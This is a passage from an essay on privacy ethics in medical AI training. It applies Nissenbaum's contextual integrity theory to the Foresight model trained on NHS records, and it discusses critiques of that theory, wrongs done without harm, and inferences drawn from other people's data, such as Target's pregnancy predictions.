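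Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five parameters: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle" (the condition under which the information is shared, such as in confidence or with consent). The table applies them to Foresight.

| Parameter | A patient tells a GP about depression | The NHS collects GP records for the pandemic | Researchers train Foresight |
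|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient | The GP practice | NHS England |
| Recipient | The GP | NHS England | Researchers in its secure environment |
| Type of information | Symptoms and feelings | Coded medical history | Coded medical history |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | Without individual consent, for COVID-19 purposes only | The same restriction, if the project kept to it |

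The dispute over Foresight was mostly about the last row. The same researchers could have used the same records for an ordinary COVID-19 study without much protest. The doctors objected to the use, which none of the five parameters directly describes. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has proposed adding use as a sixth parameter, and Nissenbaum has come to think this may be necessary.

A practice can break a norm without being wrong. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, then compares them with the new practice on the interests of everyone affected, wider values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the setting. In health care, patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. But the purposes of health care can also count against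 a patient's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease. A defender of Foresight could admit that the project broke a norm and still argue that it was justified because it would improve care. That argument would need evidence of benefit, and the team has not published results.

The theory also applies to what a model infers. Nissenbaum rejects the assumption, common among companies, that if they may hold some harmless data, they may also hold whatever they can work out from it. If a shop works out from purchases of vitamins and toiletries that a customer is pregnant, the norms for pregnancy should govern that conclusion, not the norms for shopping lists. There may even be a case for restricting the purchase data because of what it can reveal. In *Ethics of the Use of Social Media as Training Data*, Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion for health AI, arguing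 that researchers need users' explicit consent to train on their posts, especially when the data include sensitive labels such as those related to neurodiversity.

Nissenbaum concedes that her theory has trouble with raw signals such as mouse clicks, which have no obvious meaning and so don't count as any particular type of information. Model parameters seem to raise the same difficulty. When a hospital sends a file of parameters to a university, it is hard to say what type of information the file contains, or even who its subject is, until somebody prompts the model and sees what comes out.

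Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, makes a more practical objection. Judging a new technology under the theory often requires choosing an older setting to compare it with, as when scholars compared search engines to public libraries, and then deciding whether the new practice serves that setting's purposes. Several critics have complained that careful people could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Diamantis adds that a company with money and experience will usually argue these points better in court than an individual can, so even judges who applied the theory sincerely would tend to favour companies. For example, a firm that trains on therapy transcripts would compare itself to a medical researcher, while the patients would compare it to someone selling their files.

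Diamantis doesn't offer a better theory and admits that the others may be worse. The objection is also weaker for an ethics board, which has no opposing parties to choose between. But a board hears mainly from the researchers, and patients usually don't know there is anything to contest.

### Wronging someone without harming them

Another view is that using someone without their consent can wrong them even if nothing bad follows. Supporters of the biospecimen proposal relied on something like this when they spoke of autonomy and ownership, and so does the argument for a right not to be simulated. The view has to be reconstructed to apply to training. Suppose a friend reads your diary while you are away, tells nobody and soon forgets it. You are no worse off, but the friend has wronged you, because it was up to you who read it. If patients have the same kind of say over their therapy notes,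 a company that trains on the notes without asking wrongs them, even if the model never reveals a word.

The argument's weak point is its comparison of training to reading. The friend learned your secrets, but a training run may adjust a model's parameters without anyone seeing the notes. If using someone's data is enough to wrong them, then a hospital also wrongs a patient when it counts her chart in a table of diabetics over sixty. Some people may accept that conclusion, but then much of public health research would wrong nearly everyone, and the complaint would no longer be about training in particular.

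A narrower version is easier to defend. A hospital wrongs a patient if it uses her records for a purpose it promised to avoid, or if it ignores her decision to opt out. A developer who copies a person's voice after being asked not to also wrongs that person. These wrongs don't depend on a leak or on whether the work counts as intervention or analysis. The hospital would wrong the patient just as much if it had only used her records to compile a table.

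Judging a project by its risk can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by consent. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients who opted out, and careful tests show that the model has memorized nothing. The project poses little risk, but it still wrongs those patients. If every patient had agreed to the training and the model then repeated their letters to strangers, the hospital would have done far more damage, even though it had permission to train.

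### When other people's data are enough

A further limit of consent, which de-identification shares, is that data from people who agree to share it can be used to infer facts about people who don't. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) use the example of the US retailer Target, which knew that some customers were expecting a child because they had joined its baby shower registry. Analysts found out what these women tended to buy, then looked for the same pattern in other customers' purchases. Those customers had never told Target that they were pregnant, and refusing to join the registry did not protect them.

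Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people's willingness to disclose something exposes everyone who resembles them. One person's refusal does little to prevent this. If analysts estimate from 1,000 women what share of pregnant customers buy a certain lotion, leaving one woman out changes the estimate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Differential privacy doesn't protect people from inferences drawn from other people's data either, as in the example of the smoker's insurance premium.

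Removing names doesn't help much either. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that a company can recognise a returning browser without knowing whose it is. It can then guess that the user has a certain illness, without finding their medical file, and change the prices or adverts they see.

Consent can still matter, because other people's data can reveal what someone probably has in common with them, but not the wording of that person's letters or the sound of their voice. In the study that simulated American adults from long interviews, using each person's own material raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over relying on the sample's most common answers. A participant who withdrew could remove roughly that gain, but the accuracy that came from the common answers would remain.

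Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent and anonymity, but they think neither should be the only protection. In medicine, a patient sees a consent form only after reviewers have judged that the study is worth its risks. When a team in the US trains a model on de-identified charts, often nobody makes that judgement, because removing the names takes the place of both consent and review. A consent requirement alone would not have protected the customers who never joined Target's registry. Protecting them would have required somebody to decide whether a shop should predict pregnancies at all.
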